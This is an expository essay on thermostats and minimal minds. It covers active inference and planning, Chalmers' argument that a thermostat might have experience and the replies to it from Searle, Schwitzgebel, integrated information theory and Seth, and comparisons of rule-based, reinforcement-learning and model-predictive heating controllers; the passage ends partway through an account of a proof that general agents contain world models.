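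Suppose an animal must choose where to spend the night, and prefers a 90 per cent chance that its skin will register "warm" at dawn. The skin's reading is always correct on open ground and in a burrow, but in a thicket the wind makes it wrong one time in ten.

| Place | Chance body is warm | Chance of "warm" reading | Risk (bits) | Ambiguity (bits) | G (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open ground** | 50% | 50% | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
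| **Burrow** | 80% | 80% | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| **Thicket** | 87.5% | 80% | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The animal chooses the burrow, although its body is more likely to be warm in the thicket, because the formula's preferences are for readings, not body temperatures, and because unreliable readings raise the score. This choice may suit an animal that has to act on its readings during the night, but it makes less sense for one that will be asleep. A similar question came up with the ice cube, about whether a thermostat's goal concerns the room or the metal strip, and planning alone does not answer it.

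Because ambiguity counts against a plan, the third creature may also act just to find something out. Planning would help the thermostat that could not tell ice on its strip from a reversed heater connection. It could predict what would happen if it signalled the heater to switch off for ten minutes. If the connection is reversed, the signal will turn the heater on and warm the strip. If there is ice on the strip, the strip will stay cold. The thermostat can then run the test and change its wiring only if the strip warms up.

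The test works only if the thermostat's model includes the true explanation. If the heater has burnt out, the strip will stay cold and the thermostat will wrongly infer that the ice is the cause. Planning also takes time and energy, and Corcoran and colleagues assume that its benefits outweigh this in the long run.

### Three simulated bodies

Tschantz and colleagues (2022) simulated all three kinds of control using body temperature. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) describes their homeostatic agent as a predictive coding network, which works by reducing the errors in its own predictions. It responded automatically when the state of its body changed. Tschantz and colleagues made the allostatic agent's set point depend on what the agent inferred about the outside world, so that it could begin to respond in advance.

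The goal-directed agent combined such a network with a planner, a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), which is a standard way to represent choices when an agent can observe only part of the situation. The planner predicted future body temperatures and favored actions that would keep them close to the preferred temperature, which Tschantz and colleagues set at zero on the model's scale.

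Changing the precision of the error signals from the body also changed how sensitive the agent was to its own temperature, and could make it fail to correct a disturbance. The free-energy formula for a heating controller shows why. In that formula, the drive to act is the sensor's precision times the gap between the reading and the estimate. Suppose the reading is 3 degrees above the set point and the prior has a precision of 1. If the sensor's precision is also 1, the best estimate is 1.5 degrees above the set point and the drive is 1.5. If the sensor's precision is only 0.1, the same reading gives an estimate about 0.27 degrees above the set point and a drive of about 0.27, so the controller hardly responds.

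The simulations show that three different generative models can produce the three kinds of control, and that a planner can work through a simpler regulator instead of replacing it. They don't show that animals use these models, or that the more elaborate ones are worth the extra computation. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) notes that such simulations need a lot of computation because the agents maintain and update generative models. It adds that researchers still have to evaluate the benefits of allostatic over purely homeostatic control, particularly in social settings.

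### Where cognition begins

Corcoran and colleagues count only the third creature as cognitive. In their view, a cognitive organism must be able to detach itself from the present by representing situations it is not currently sensing and using those representations to reduce its uncertainty. A homeostatic regulator cannot do this, and neither can a creature that only anticipates regular changes. They think all three creatures represent something, so representation alone does not make a creature cognitive.

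They think rodents, crows and primates show signs of the required ability. They do not rule out bacteria, plants or other organisms without nervous systems. If experiments showed that *E. coli* actively sought information to plan its movements, they would count it as cognitive. They also concede that they may be wrong about the boundary. They say a single scale would be better if sophisticated thought emerges as anticipatory regulation becomes more elaborate.

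Other philosophers who work with the free energy principle say cognition begins lower, at allostatic control. They object that on the stricter view an organism could learn, remember and make decisions without being cognitive. They also point to organisms without brains that prepare for the future. In 2008 Tagkopoulos and colleagues reported that *E. coli* warmed from 25 to 37 °C, as happens when an animal swallows them, start to shut down their oxygen-based respiration before the oxygen runs out. The bacteria lost this response when the researchers evolved them in conditions where warming came before a rise in oxygen, so the link between warmth and respiration was not fixed by their chemistry.

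In a 2008 experiment, Saigusa and colleagues exposed a slime mould to three cooler, drier spells at hourly intervals. The mould slowed down each time, and it slowed down again when a fourth spell was due, even though conditions had stayed warm and humid.

Defenders of the allostatic line say that such organisms choose actions that minimise expected free energy, because they accept some harm now to avoid worse harm later. But an organism can do this without comparing possible futures. In each bacterium, warmth may trigger the change in respiration as directly as a cold strip closes a thermostat's switch. Natural selection eliminated the bacteria that did worse over many generations, so no single bacterium had to compare the alternatives. The slime mould is a better example because it learned the rhythm within hours, but learning a rhythm only requires anticipation, which the second creature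 already has.

Corcoran and colleagues also argue that an organism must weigh the value of information even to learn a useful model. An organism that pursues only known rewards may keep collecting evidence that supports its bad habits. In a 2020 simulation of bacterial movement, Tschantz and colleagues found that agents guided by expected free energy avoided this trap. However, those agents predicted the results of their actions, so they had the ability that Corcoran and colleagues require. The simulation doesn't show whether living bacteria have it.

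Much of this dispute is about which ability should be called "cognition", since Corcoran and colleagues accept that all living things may be allostatic. But experimenters can test for planning whatever they call it. Suppose an animal always sleeps in the same burrow, and one afternoon it sees that the burrow has flooded. An animal that plans will go somewhere else that night because its prediction about the burrow has changed, while one acting from habit will probably return at least once.

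### Pendulums, bacteria and the power grid

Kirchhoff and colleagues (2018) distinguished "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam are an example of the mere kind. They can push each other into step, so an observer can describe each clock as inferring what the other is doing. In adaptive active inference, a system chooses its actions according to what it expects them to lead to. Kirchhoff and colleagues attributed this to living things in general. Corcoran and colleagues can imagine a living creature that only reacts, and they treat a model of the consequences of action as a mark of cognition rather than of life.

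Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, objects that the free energy principle itself does not distinguish in kind between a pendulum and a person. Both return to a stable state after a disturbance, though people do so in far more complicated ways. Supporters of the principle must then either treat talk of intentions as merely a useful description or attribute intentions to pendulums too.

Adding foresight does not remove the objection. Nave's example is the control centre for Britain's electricity grid, which holds the transmission lines at 400 kilovolts. It forecasts demand and the weather, and can draw on water stored above a Welsh power station when millions of people make their morning coffee. Nave sees no reason in principle why it could not run entirely by itself. But if the power failed, its wires and transistors would stay intact, and it could carry on as before once the power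 returned. A bacterium without energy falls apart, because it has to keep rebuilding itself. Nave holds that only systems that must keep rebuilding themselves have their own existence as a goal.

This is a good objection to attempts to derive agency from free energy alone. It is weaker against Corcoran and colleagues, who agree that the principle is neutral about cognition and base their boundary on how a system works inside. But planning is separate from having something at stake, since an automatic grid controller could plan with no stake of its own, and a bacterium's life can be at stake even though it plans nothing.

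### A thermostat that plans

A thermostat that compares actions before taking them is simple to build. Suppose it is 5 °C outside, the room loses a tenth of the difference between inside and outside each hour, and the heater adds 3 degrees an hour. Every 15 minutes, the thermostat predicts the temperature 15 minutes later with the heater on and with it off, and chooses the setting whose predicted temperature is closer to 20 °C. At 19.8 °C it predicts 20.2 with the heater on and 19.4 with it off, so it turns the heater on. At 20.2 °C it predicts 20.6 and 19.8, so it turns the heater off.

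This thermostat switches at exactly 20 °C, as would an ordinary one that had no dead band and checked the temperature equally often. In these conditions they behave identically, but only the planning thermostat represents the result of an action it doesn't take. Corcoran and colleagues limit their claim to living things, but if we applied their criterion to machines, only the planning thermostat would be minimally cognitive. People who find that too generous could require longer plans or more alternatives, but it is hard to justify any particular threshold.

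If the owner installs a heater twice as powerful, the ordinary thermostat still turns it on just below 20 °C, and the room temperature overshoots. Once the planning thermostat has the figure for the new heater's power, it waits until the room has cooled to about 19.6 °C, because turning the heater on sooner would take the room further from 20 °C than waiting would.

An engineer could copy the planning thermostat by working out its choices in advance and storing them in a table. This would be easy if the choice depended only on the room temperature and the heater's power. But if it depended on the last 24 hourly readings, and each reading could have ten values, the table would need 10²⁴ rows. If the insulation then deteriorated, someone might have to recalculate much of the table, whereas the planner would need only one new number. A table can reproduce planning in situations its maker foresaw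 because the maker has already done the calculations, as an engineer does when building in a fixed Kalman gain.

The step from reacting to anticipating is gradual, since a memory can cover a second, an hour or a day. The step to planning is sharper, because a system either represents the result of an action it might not take or doesn't. Systems that can plan differ from one another by degree.

### Planning and feeling cold

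Cognition and experience need not begin at the same point, although some theorists connect the two. Friston (2018) argued that self-consciousness requires a model with "temporal thickness", which lets a creature infer the consequences of its own actions. *Consciousness in active inference* also starts from allostasis to explain how the experience of being a self arises. But *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (2026), as its title suggests, allows for anticipatory regulation without feeling.

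Corcoran and colleagues do not claim that their boundary applies to experience. They describe the expectations of simple organisms as unconscious, and say that perception in their sense doesn't require conscious sensation. This caution seems right, because someone who falls into icy water feels cold immediately, before considering any options. The feeling seems to depend on how far the body is from its normal temperature, which a regulator can detect without planning.

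Someone who thinks feeling cold depends on planning could reply that only creatures able to plan feel cold, even when they are not planning. But they would have to explain why the ability to plan matters to a feeling that does not involve planning. The planning thermostat compares two futures with a few lines of arithmetic, and hardly anyone would take this as evidence that it feels cold. If feeling cold does not depend on planning, an ordinary thermostat's inability to plan does not show that it feels nothing.

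## Chalmers' thermostat: could the simplest regulator have experience?

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) looked for a feature that would rule out experience in a thermostat and found nothing obvious. He concluded that there might be something it is like to be a thermostat, but he did not claim to have shown that there is.

### Differences that make a difference

Chalmers began with Shannon's idea that information is one state selected from a set of possible states, and with the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's slogan that information is "a difference that makes a difference". A light switch can rest in countless positions, but each one leaves the lamp either on or off, so the switch has two information states. Its colour doesn't count, because it has no effect on the lamp.

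Experiences also form ordered sets. Colours, for example, vary along three dimensions, and some are more alike than others. Chalmers reasoned that the visual cortex must have states that differ from one another in the same pattern, since people can match colours and say which of two is darker.

Chalmers proposes, as a law of nature, that information has both a physical aspect and an experiential one. Under this double-aspect principle, every experience has a matching information state in the brain, and at least some physical information states have a matching experience.

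Chalmers' main support for the principle came from how people talk about experience. Imagine a machine that sorts light into colours and passes on only the result. If someone asks it how red differs from green, it can't mention wavelengths, because the part that answers never receives them. It can only reply that the two are different. People say much the same about red and green. He argued that if information states explain why people judge that they have indescribable experiences, the same states may be the basis of those experiences.

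This is a reasonable argument about creatures that make such judgements, but a thermostat makes none, so Chalmers needed other arguments to extend his conclusion to thermostats. Someone could accept this argument and still think that information has an experiential aspect only when a system can use it to make judgements about its own states.

### Down the scale from people to thermostats

The thermostat in the book controls a cooler as well as a heater, so it has three information states, which lead to heating, cooling and no action. If all information has an experiential aspect, each state comes with its own simple experience. Chalmers suggested picturing a field of vision that is all black, all white or all grey, then said that even this was far too rich. He expected the experiences to be so simple that people could no more imagine them than a blind person can imagine sight.

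The idea came from Chalmers' reply to the philosopher Dan Lloyd, who had proposed very simple artificial neural networks as models of consciousness. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers asked why Lloyd had stopped at networks when a thermostat is simpler still. A thermostat also turns an input into an output, and it distinguishes hot from cold much as Lloyd's example network, NETtalk, distinguishes the sounds of English. Chalmers also offered a two-unit "superthermostat" for readers who wanted a more complex example. He thought that Lloyd's reasoning contained a real insight but had also gone wrong, because even if a network had experiences, that would not explain why it had them.

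It is very hard to state what experience requires. It can't require the ability to report experiences, since dogs and cats seem to have experiences they can't report. It apparently doesn't require thinking about one's own experiences either, because people see the edges of their visual field without thinking about seeing them. Complexity alone doesn't explain experience. Life requires complexity because adaptation and reproduction do, but nobody has identified a function that would make experience require it too. In the commentary, Chalmers suggested that the most important feature of colour vision is that the brain makes distinctions and uses them to control behaviour, which a very simple system can also do.

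In the book, Chalmers worked down a scale from dogs to thermostats. Few people doubt that dogs are conscious, and mice probably are too, since their senses make many distinctions even if they have little sense of self. Lizards, fish and slugs make fewer distinctions. Experience might become simpler along with perception at each step. If it disappeared somewhere above the slug, either a fairly rich experience would stop abruptly or some animals would perceive a great deal while experiencing very little. Below the slug are small neural networks and then the thermostat, which makes one or two distinctions and acts on them.

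Chalmers had three reasons for extending experience to even the simplest systems. First, a thermostat lacks nothing that experience obviously requires. Second, any cut-off looks arbitrary, because it would be odd if a system with n elements had no experience and one with n + 1 elements had some. Third, if experience is a fundamental property of nature, it would be odd for it to appear only late in the history of the universe and only in a few complex systems, since other fundamental properties are also found in simple ones.

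If we can't find an obvious requirement for experience that a thermostat fails to meet, that is weak evidence that it has experience, because a requirement can exist without being obvious. Before modern biology, nobody could have said exactly what a growing crystal lacks that a bacterium has, but the crystal still wasn't alive. Chalmers could fairly answer that he was asking only for an open mind.

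The appeal to fundamental properties depends on Chalmers' dualism, the view that experience is not physical and that special laws of nature connect it to the physical world. Even for a dualist, the appeal supports attributing experience to simple things in general, not to thermostats in particular. A fundamental and widespread property can still be missing from some things, as electric charge is from photons. The particles in a thermostat might also each have some tiny experience without the thermostat as a whole having any. Chalmers called how such tiny experiences could combine into a person's an enormous open question.

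### What Chalmers left open

Chalmers thought that a thermostat would have at most something like a "flash" of experience, without concepts, thought, intelligence or a sense of self. His claim is therefore independent of McCarthy's claim about beliefs.

Chalmers also replied to some common objections to the idea. One is that we find no experience when we take a thermostat apart, but we find none when we take a brain apart either. Another is that people can build a thermostat without putting experience into it, but parents also produce a child's brain without adding experience. These replies show that the objections are weak, but they give no reason to think that thermostats feel.

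Chalmers did not know whether a thermostat would experience anything while it stays in one state, or only while its state is changing. He also allowed that simple systems might have only "protophenomenal" properties, which make up experiences when combined in the right way but are not experiences themselves. Experience could then appear gradually as systems became more complex, but this view relies on a class of properties that nobody understands.

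Panpsychism is the view that everything has a mind, or at least some experience. If all information has an experiential aspect, this comes close to panpsychism, since even a rock expands and contracts with heat and so has information states. Chalmers still hesitated to call a rock conscious. He saw a thermostat as a single information-processing system with one standard set of states, but a rock as just an object that may contain many such systems. Any experiences those systems had would not belong to the rock, just as Chalmers' own experiences did not belong to his office.

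This distinction depends partly on what people use things for. Suppose a thermostat's metal strip also moves a needle along a scale. The strip has three states relative to the heater and cooler, but a continuous range of states relative to the needle. We treat the three as standard because we bought the device to control the heating. If all information has an experiential aspect, the continuous range has one too, and so does every set of states in the rock.

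Chalmers found this multiplication of experiences harder to accept than a conscious thermostat. A brain contains many slightly different sets of information states, so his own head might contain several subjects with experiences very close to his. He therefore considered restricting the principle, perhaps to certain kinds of causation or to information that is amplified until it has large effects. A thermostat would easily pass that second test, since a tiny movement of the strip can turn on a large heater. Chalmers suspected that some restriction applied, but that thermostats might satisfy it.

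Chalmers was much more confident of his dualism than of panpsychism, and he thought his ideas about information were probably not the key to a theory of consciousness. His position seems to have changed little. In a 2015 essay on panpsychism, he wrote that he was confident neither that the view was true nor that it was false.

### A thermometer would do as well

None of this depends on regulation. If someone replaces the heater and cooler with three coloured lamps, the thermostat becomes a crude thermometer. It still has three information states, each with its own effect, so the case for its having experience is just as strong. A thermostat with its connections reversed also has three states.

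If Chalmers is right that all information comes with experience, the simplest regulators are not the simplest things with experience, because a light switch has only two states and regulates nothing. The thermostat is a good example for him because it is familiar and senses something. But his argument does not depend on the thermostat correcting errors, so it cannot support the idea that mind begins with regulation.

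### Does a thermostat have too little structure?

In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, a review of Chalmers' book, Searle (1997) called panpsychism absurd. He argued that brains cause consciousness through specific biological processes, so anything else that causes it must have at least the minimum causal powers that brains need to do so, just as a diesel engine must match a petrol engine's power to drive a car as fast. He thought the thermostat on his wall did not have "enough structure even to be a remote candidate" for consciousness.

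He added that "thermostat" does not name a kind of physical object. A bimetallic strip can do the job, and so can a column of mercury or a person who watches a thermometer and turns the furnace on and off. These share no mechanism that could produce experience.

In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Chalmers replied that the required causal powers were simply the powers to produce consciousness, which does not help anyone identify the systems that have them. Whether a thermostat has enough structure was the question in dispute, and Searle had not said what structure was needed. The variety of thermostats is not a problem for Chalmers either, because he held that experience depends on a system's organisation, not its material.

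Searle answered that there is evidence about which processes matter for consciousness. An anaesthetic or a blow to the head disrupts particular processes in the brain, and the person loses consciousness. Thermostats have nothing resembling those processes. In a longer response on his website, Chalmers said this shows only which systems we know to be conscious. He said it might justify agnosticism about whether other systems are conscious, but not denying that they are.

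That is correct as a point of logic, but it also shows how hard the unrestricted principle would be to test. During dreamless sleep, the brain uses plenty of information to regulate breathing, apparently without any experience. This looks like a counterexample, but Chalmers said of unconscious processing in general that, if all information has an experiential aspect, the experiences exist and belong to some other subject within the same brain. That reply makes it hard to see what observation could count against the principle.

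Searle also objected that information exists only for an observer. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age only for someone who can interpret them. Chalmers has the stronger argument, because information in his sense doesn't require an observer. A lamp responds to its switch whether or not anyone is watching. Chalmers accepted that everything carries some information, but pointed out that everything with weight also has mass, and the sun's gravity still depends on how much mass it has.

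Searle read the book as a defence of panpsychism, while Chalmers said he had explored the view and remained agnostic. The text supports Chalmers, since he states the principle for "at least some" information and discusses versions with and without a restriction.

### Could consciousness have borderline cases?

The argument about n and n + 1 elements assumes that a system either has experience or doesn't. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, rejects that assumption. He sets out four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, a sharp line separates conscious things from the rest, or there are borderline cases with no definite answer. He argues for the last. Removing one hair never makes a man bald, even though some men are bald and others aren't. Most scientific theories likewise base consciousness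 on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely a brain shares information.

Chalmers had anticipated the comparison. He argued that baldness can be vague because it depends on more basic facts about hairs, but if experience is fundamental, it doesn't depend on more basic facts in this way. His reply is consistent, but it means the threshold argument works mainly for people who already accept his dualism. Someone who thinks experience consists of physical processes can expect it to have blurred edges, as most things made of physical processes do.

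Many people find borderline experience impossible to imagine. Even very faint experience is still experience, so it seems that there must be either something it is like to be a snail or nothing. Schwitzgebel replies that they mistakenly try to imagine what a borderline state would be like, when by definition there is nothing definite that it is like. The philosopher Michael Antony argues that anyone who fully grasps a vague concept must be able to conceive of its borderline cases. Schwitzgebel answers that our grasp of consciousness may be incomplete, as people's grasp of gold was in 1500.

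He also considers the idea that consciousness appears suddenly, as ice does when water freezes. But freezing changes many of water's properties together, and animals show no such jump between one species and the next. If only experience changed, while memory, attention and behaviour stayed almost the same, the change would hardly affect what an animal did.

Another possibility is that consciousness begins with the smallest possible amount. Schwitzgebel agrees that anyone looking for this minimum will be led toward things like Chalmers' thermostat, because even a lizard has complex vision and so, if it is conscious at all, probably has more than the minimum. He takes this as a reason to doubt that such a minimum exists.

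Panpsychists still have to decide which systems are conscious. If an electron is conscious, they have to say whether any two electrons also form a conscious system. If every combination of particles counts, Schwitzgebel estimates that each particle in a person's body belongs to about 10 to the power of 10⁷⁹ conscious systems. If only some combinations count, the boundary between those that do and those that don't must be either sharp or blurred. Chalmers faced the same choice when he worried about near-copies of himself.

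The possibility of borderline cases removes a reason for thinking that thermostats have experience, but it doesn't show that they have none. Whether they do depends on where the grey area lies. Schwitzgebel mentions jellyfish, snails and lizards as candidates for borderline cases, depending on which theory is right.

### Theories that name a missing ingredient

Some theories of consciousness require something that a thermostat lacks. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, such as memory, speech and planning. A thermostat has only a sensor and a switch, so it has no such processes to share information between.

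A thermostat doesn't share its temperature reading in the relevant sense, because only the switch uses it, even though the switch is all there is to receive it. A house controller that sends the same reading to the boiler, the blinds, a fire alarm and a record of past temperatures would come a little closer to sharing it widely. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel points out that an artificial system could make information available to some of its later processes and not others, which might leave it in the grey area. An ordinary thermostat is far below that grey area.

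According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious when the system also represents itself as being in that state. A thermostat represents at most the temperature. An indicator lamp that lights when the heater is on responds to the thermostat's own state, but the thermostat doesn't use the lamp. Chalmers doubted these theories for animals as well as machines, since a dog might consciously see a ball without thinking about its own seeing.

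His more general reply was that theories of both kinds may explain how a brain shares or reports information, but do not explain why any experience comes with it. They could therefore describe what accompanies experience in people without showing that experience requires it.

Chalmers nevertheless accepted that, in people, experience goes with information that is directly available for the overall control of behaviour. He thought this idea was too vague and complicated to use as a basic law. But the correlation is the best evidence anyone has about how information relates to experience, and it comes from brains in which much information seems not to be conscious. Extending experience to all information goes well beyond that evidence, while global workspace theory stays closer to it.

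### A loop that closes through the room

Simple systems qualify as conscious more easily under integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. The theory holds that consciousness depends on integrated information, which is how much a system's present state reveals about the system's past and future beyond what its parts reveal separately. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) notes that, under the theory, even a photodiode that is either on or off is minimally conscious, because its integrated information is not zero.

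However, the theory requires physical feedback inside a system for it to be conscious, as Hanson and Walker (2019) explain in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*. A device whose signals travel only forwards, from sensor to output, therefore scores zero.

In the simplest thermostat, the strip moves the switch directly, but the switch affects the strip only through the air of the room, so the loop closes outside the device. We can use a very simple model to infer from the theory's rules whether this loop counts. Suppose the switch will be on at the next step if the room is cold now, and the room will be warm at the next step if the switch is on now.

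| Now | Next step |
|---|---|
| Switch on, room cold | Switch on, room warm |
| Switch on, room warm | Switch off, room warm |
| Switch off, room warm | Switch off, room cold |
| Switch off, room cold | Switch on, room cold |

Someone who knows the present state of both the switch and the room can predict both next states exactly, but knowing only the switch's present position doesn't help predict its next one. The theory's calculations assume that all four combinations of states are equally likely, so a switch that is on now is equally likely to be on or off next. The same is true of the room. The pair therefore has integrated information, while the thermostat on its own has none, and the theory's rules don't exclude a loop for being partly made of air.

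In this model the loop counts, but any experience would belong to the thermostat, heater and room together. A thermostat with a dead band is less clear-cut because the next position of its switch depends partly on the current one, which gives the device a small loop of its own.

*Integrated information theory* also holds, according to Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), that a patch of matter is conscious only if it has more integrated information than every other patch that overlaps it. The switch and the room affect each other slowly, through a single narrow channel, whereas atoms inside the metal strip affect their neighbours constantly and in both directions. If some piece of the strip has more integrated information than the whole heating loop, that piece excludes the loop, and neither the thermostat nor the heated room is a conscious subject.

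Under the theory, the thermostat's matter would still be conscious in a minimal sense. Barrett and colleagues explain that the theory divides all of space, without gaps, into conscious patches, most of which have almost no content. They suggest calling these minimal cases "proto-consciousness", which is close to Chalmers' protophenomenal properties. But a tiny patch of metal would have this proto-consciousness whether it was part of a thermostat or a paper clip.

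Nobody can check the answer for a real thermostat, because nobody has calculated integrated information for any real physical system. The calculation requires the probability of each next state given only the present one. But the walls of a real house store heat, so whether a warm room will still be warm in ten minutes depends partly on how long the heater has been running. Barrett and colleagues say the theory's quantities are not well defined when a description of the system has this kind of memory.

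The result also depends on how finely one divides the system. *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics* (2014) considers an earlier version of the theory, which gave a photodiode one bit of integrated information because it has two states. But the electrons in its wire fluctuate among a great many states, so one bit describes how people use the photodiode more than what happens inside it. The paper concludes that we should stay agnostic about how much integrated information a photodiode, or anything else, generates.

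Even if these problems were solved, good regulation would not be a sign of experience under the theory. Hanson and Walker show that a system with feedback can have a counterpart without feedback that behaves identically and scores zero. Two controllers could therefore keep a room equally comfortable even if only one had the kind of loop the theory requires.

### Regulating a room and regulating a body

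Anil Seth, one of Barrett's co-authors, holds a different view, in which regulation is central. Since the mid-2010s he has combined the idea that the brain is a prediction machine with Ashby's idea of essential variables. The brain receives signals from inside the body about heartbeat, temperature, blood chemistry and the like, and predicts them to keep the body alive. Seth argues that emotions, moods and the basic feeling of being a living body arise from these predictions.

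Predictions about the body, unlike those about the outside world, are mainly for keeping it within its limits. Someone can pick up an unfamiliar object and turn it over to find out what it is, but it would be reckless to test the limits of their own blood sugar or temperature. This difference may be why a mood or a pang of hunger feels so unlike seeing a chair.

This gives Seth a reason to distinguish a thermostat from a person who feels cold. A cold person's survival is at risk, and the feeling is part of how the body protects itself. A thermostat regulates a room and is no worse off if the room freezes. Unlike Chalmers, Seth would therefore treat a thermostat and a thermometer as lacking the same thing, because neither has its own survival to protect.

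But some devices do regulate themselves. Certain electronic clocks keep their quartz crystal at a constant temperature in a tiny oven, because its frequency changes with temperature. Many computers slow down their processors when they get too hot, to prevent damage. The processor's temperature is an essential variable in nearly Ashby's sense, since the computer may permanently stop working if it gets too high. If regulating its own condition were enough for a system to have experience, these machines would have it, and so would a thermostat wired to protect itself from overheating.

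Seth would not accept them. In recent years he has defended biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on being alive. Like Nave, he stresses that living things must keep rebuilding themselves. In an animal, regulation extends down to the chemistry that does this rebuilding. A computer that controls its own temperature has no such chemistry. So for Seth, self-regulation matters as part of staying alive, and adding a self-protecting circuit to a thermostat would not be enough for consciousness.

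This answers the example of the self-regulating machine, but it raises the question of why life should matter. Chalmers saw no reason in principle why it should. He imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. The person would behave the same throughout, and he found it implausible that their experience would fade without their noticing. Seth doubts that any chip could do everything a neuron does. A neuron's signalling is bound up with its metabolism, so a chip that copied only the signals would leave out part of the neuron's activity.

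This doubt about the thought experiment is serious, but it does not show that the missing chemistry is necessary for experience. Seth presents biological naturalism as plausible, not proven. He also does not claim that life is sufficient for experience, so a bacterium might feel nothing. His view gives a reason to look for experience in living things before thermostats, but it leaves open how complex a living thing must be to have any.

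## Learned AI controllers: which of them carry a model?

It may be impossible at present to test whether a regulator feels anything, but it is easier to investigate whether it has a model, especially if people can take the machine apart. For the thermostats described so far, anyone could find the answer by reading the designer's rule. Many newer controllers learn their own rules by trial and error, so even their makers have to run experiments to find out what the rules contain.

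### Three ways to warm a room by seven

*ThermoLLM* (2026) describes three main families of building controller: fixed rules (still the most common in practice), model predictive control and reinforcement learning.

Suppose a family wants the living room to be 20 °C at 7 a.m. The room warms by 1 °C an hour with the heater on and cools by 1 °C an hour with it off. The penalty is 1 point for each hour of heating and 10 points for each degree below 20 °C at 7 a.m. It is now 5 a.m. and the room is 18 °C.

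A programmable thermostat follows a fixed rule. It stores a night set point of 15 °C, a day set point of 20 °C and the time to change between them. At five and at six it compares the room's temperature with 15 °C and leaves the heater off. At seven the room is at 16 °C, and the thermostat receives a 40-point penalty.

Model-free reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. In its simplest form, the controller keeps a table with a score for every combination of hour, temperature and action. The score estimates how many points the controller will lose from then on. Suppose that at 6 a.m. the room is at 19 °C and the controller tries leaving the heater off. By 7 a.m. the room is at 18 °C, and the controller loses 20 points. It moves the score for that choice halfway from 0 to −20, which makes it −10. If the same thing happens again, the score moves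 to −15. The scores for 5 a.m. depend on the best scores for 6 a.m., so the penalty gradually spreads back to earlier hours.

After enough mornings, the scores at 5 a.m. and 18 °C are −2 for "on" and −21 for "off". The controller picks the higher score and turns the heater on without ever predicting a temperature.

A model predictive controller predicts temperatures. It stores the two rates, 1 °C up and 1 °C down per hour, along with the penalties. At 5 a.m. it simulates every plan for the next two hours. Heating for both hours ends at 20 °C with 2 penalty points, heating for one ends at 18 °C with 21, and not heating ends at 16 °C with 40. The controller carries out the first hour of the best plan, then takes a new reading and plans again.

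The learned policy and the predictive controller behave identically until the family lowers the target from 20 °C to 18 °C. The predictive controller needs only the new target to calculate that one hour of heating is enough. The learned policy still heats for two hours, because all its scores are for reaching 20 °C. It could have adapted if it had been trained on many different targets, with the target as one of its inputs.

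The learned scores still contain some information about the room. Someone who knows the penalties can work out from the score of −20 that an hour without heating cools the room from 19 to 18 °C. But the controller only compares scores, so it would behave the same if an engineer replaced them with a list of the best actions.

### The three kinds compared in one house

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compares controllers of these kinds in a detailed simulation of a house in Brussels. A heat pump warms the house through its floor, and the controller adjusts the pump every 15 minutes. The range of acceptable temperatures is narrower when the family is at home. The simplest controller is a proportional–integral one, like the thermostat that adds up its errors, rather than an on-off thermostat.

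The table gives averages over three two-week tests. One degree-hour of discomfort means the house was one degree outside the acceptable range for an hour.

| Controller | What it stores | What it computes at each step | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proportional–integral** | Two gains and a running total of the error | A weighted sum | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| **Learned policy** | The weights of a small neural network | One pass through the network | 2.11 | 13.1 |
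| **Model predictive** | A thermal model of the house and estimates of its hidden temperatures | A plan for the next 24 hours | 2.16 | 6.5 |

The predictive controller's model has five temperatures, including those of the walls and the floor, linked by six thermal resistances. Liebeskind and colleagues fitted it to two weeks of data. A Kalman filter estimates the temperatures that the controller can't measure.

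The learned policy has no such equations. It receives 27 numbers, including the distance to each comfort limit, the time and weather forecasts. Its network turns them into a setting for the heat pump with about 73,000 multiplications. It learned from 1.2 million simulated steps, the equivalent of 34 years in the house. It takes 22 millionths of a second to choose a setting, compared with about four seconds for the predictive controller.

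The simplest controller did worst partly because it had no forecasts. About half of the discomfort it caused came in the two hours after the comfort limits changed, because it could not start heating early. The predictive controller also had more information than the learned policy, including exact forecasts of the heat given off inside the house. Even so, the learned policy did better in the mildest of the three tests.

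In *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), fixed rules and plain reinforcement learning both led to clearly higher electricity costs than predictive control. But TreeC, a method that searches for a good decision tree, came close to predictive control, even though a finished decision tree is itself a set of fixed rules. So good performance at one job is poor evidence that a controller has a model, though performance at many different jobs may be better evidence.

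### Reading a model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. They use "model" to mean a set of approximate probabilities for what each action will lead to in each state.

The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions and chooses without randomness. It can be instructed to pursue a goal, which can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach state A, then state B", or a choice between sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1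 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

In the proof, a tester offers the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose turning on the heater in a cold room makes the room comfortable by the next step with a probability of 0.7, and the tester wants to find this figure. The tester gives the agent a choice between two goals. For the first, the agent must press button A, then turn on the heater in a cold room ten times and succeed at most six times. For the second, it must press button B, then do the same but succeed more than six times.

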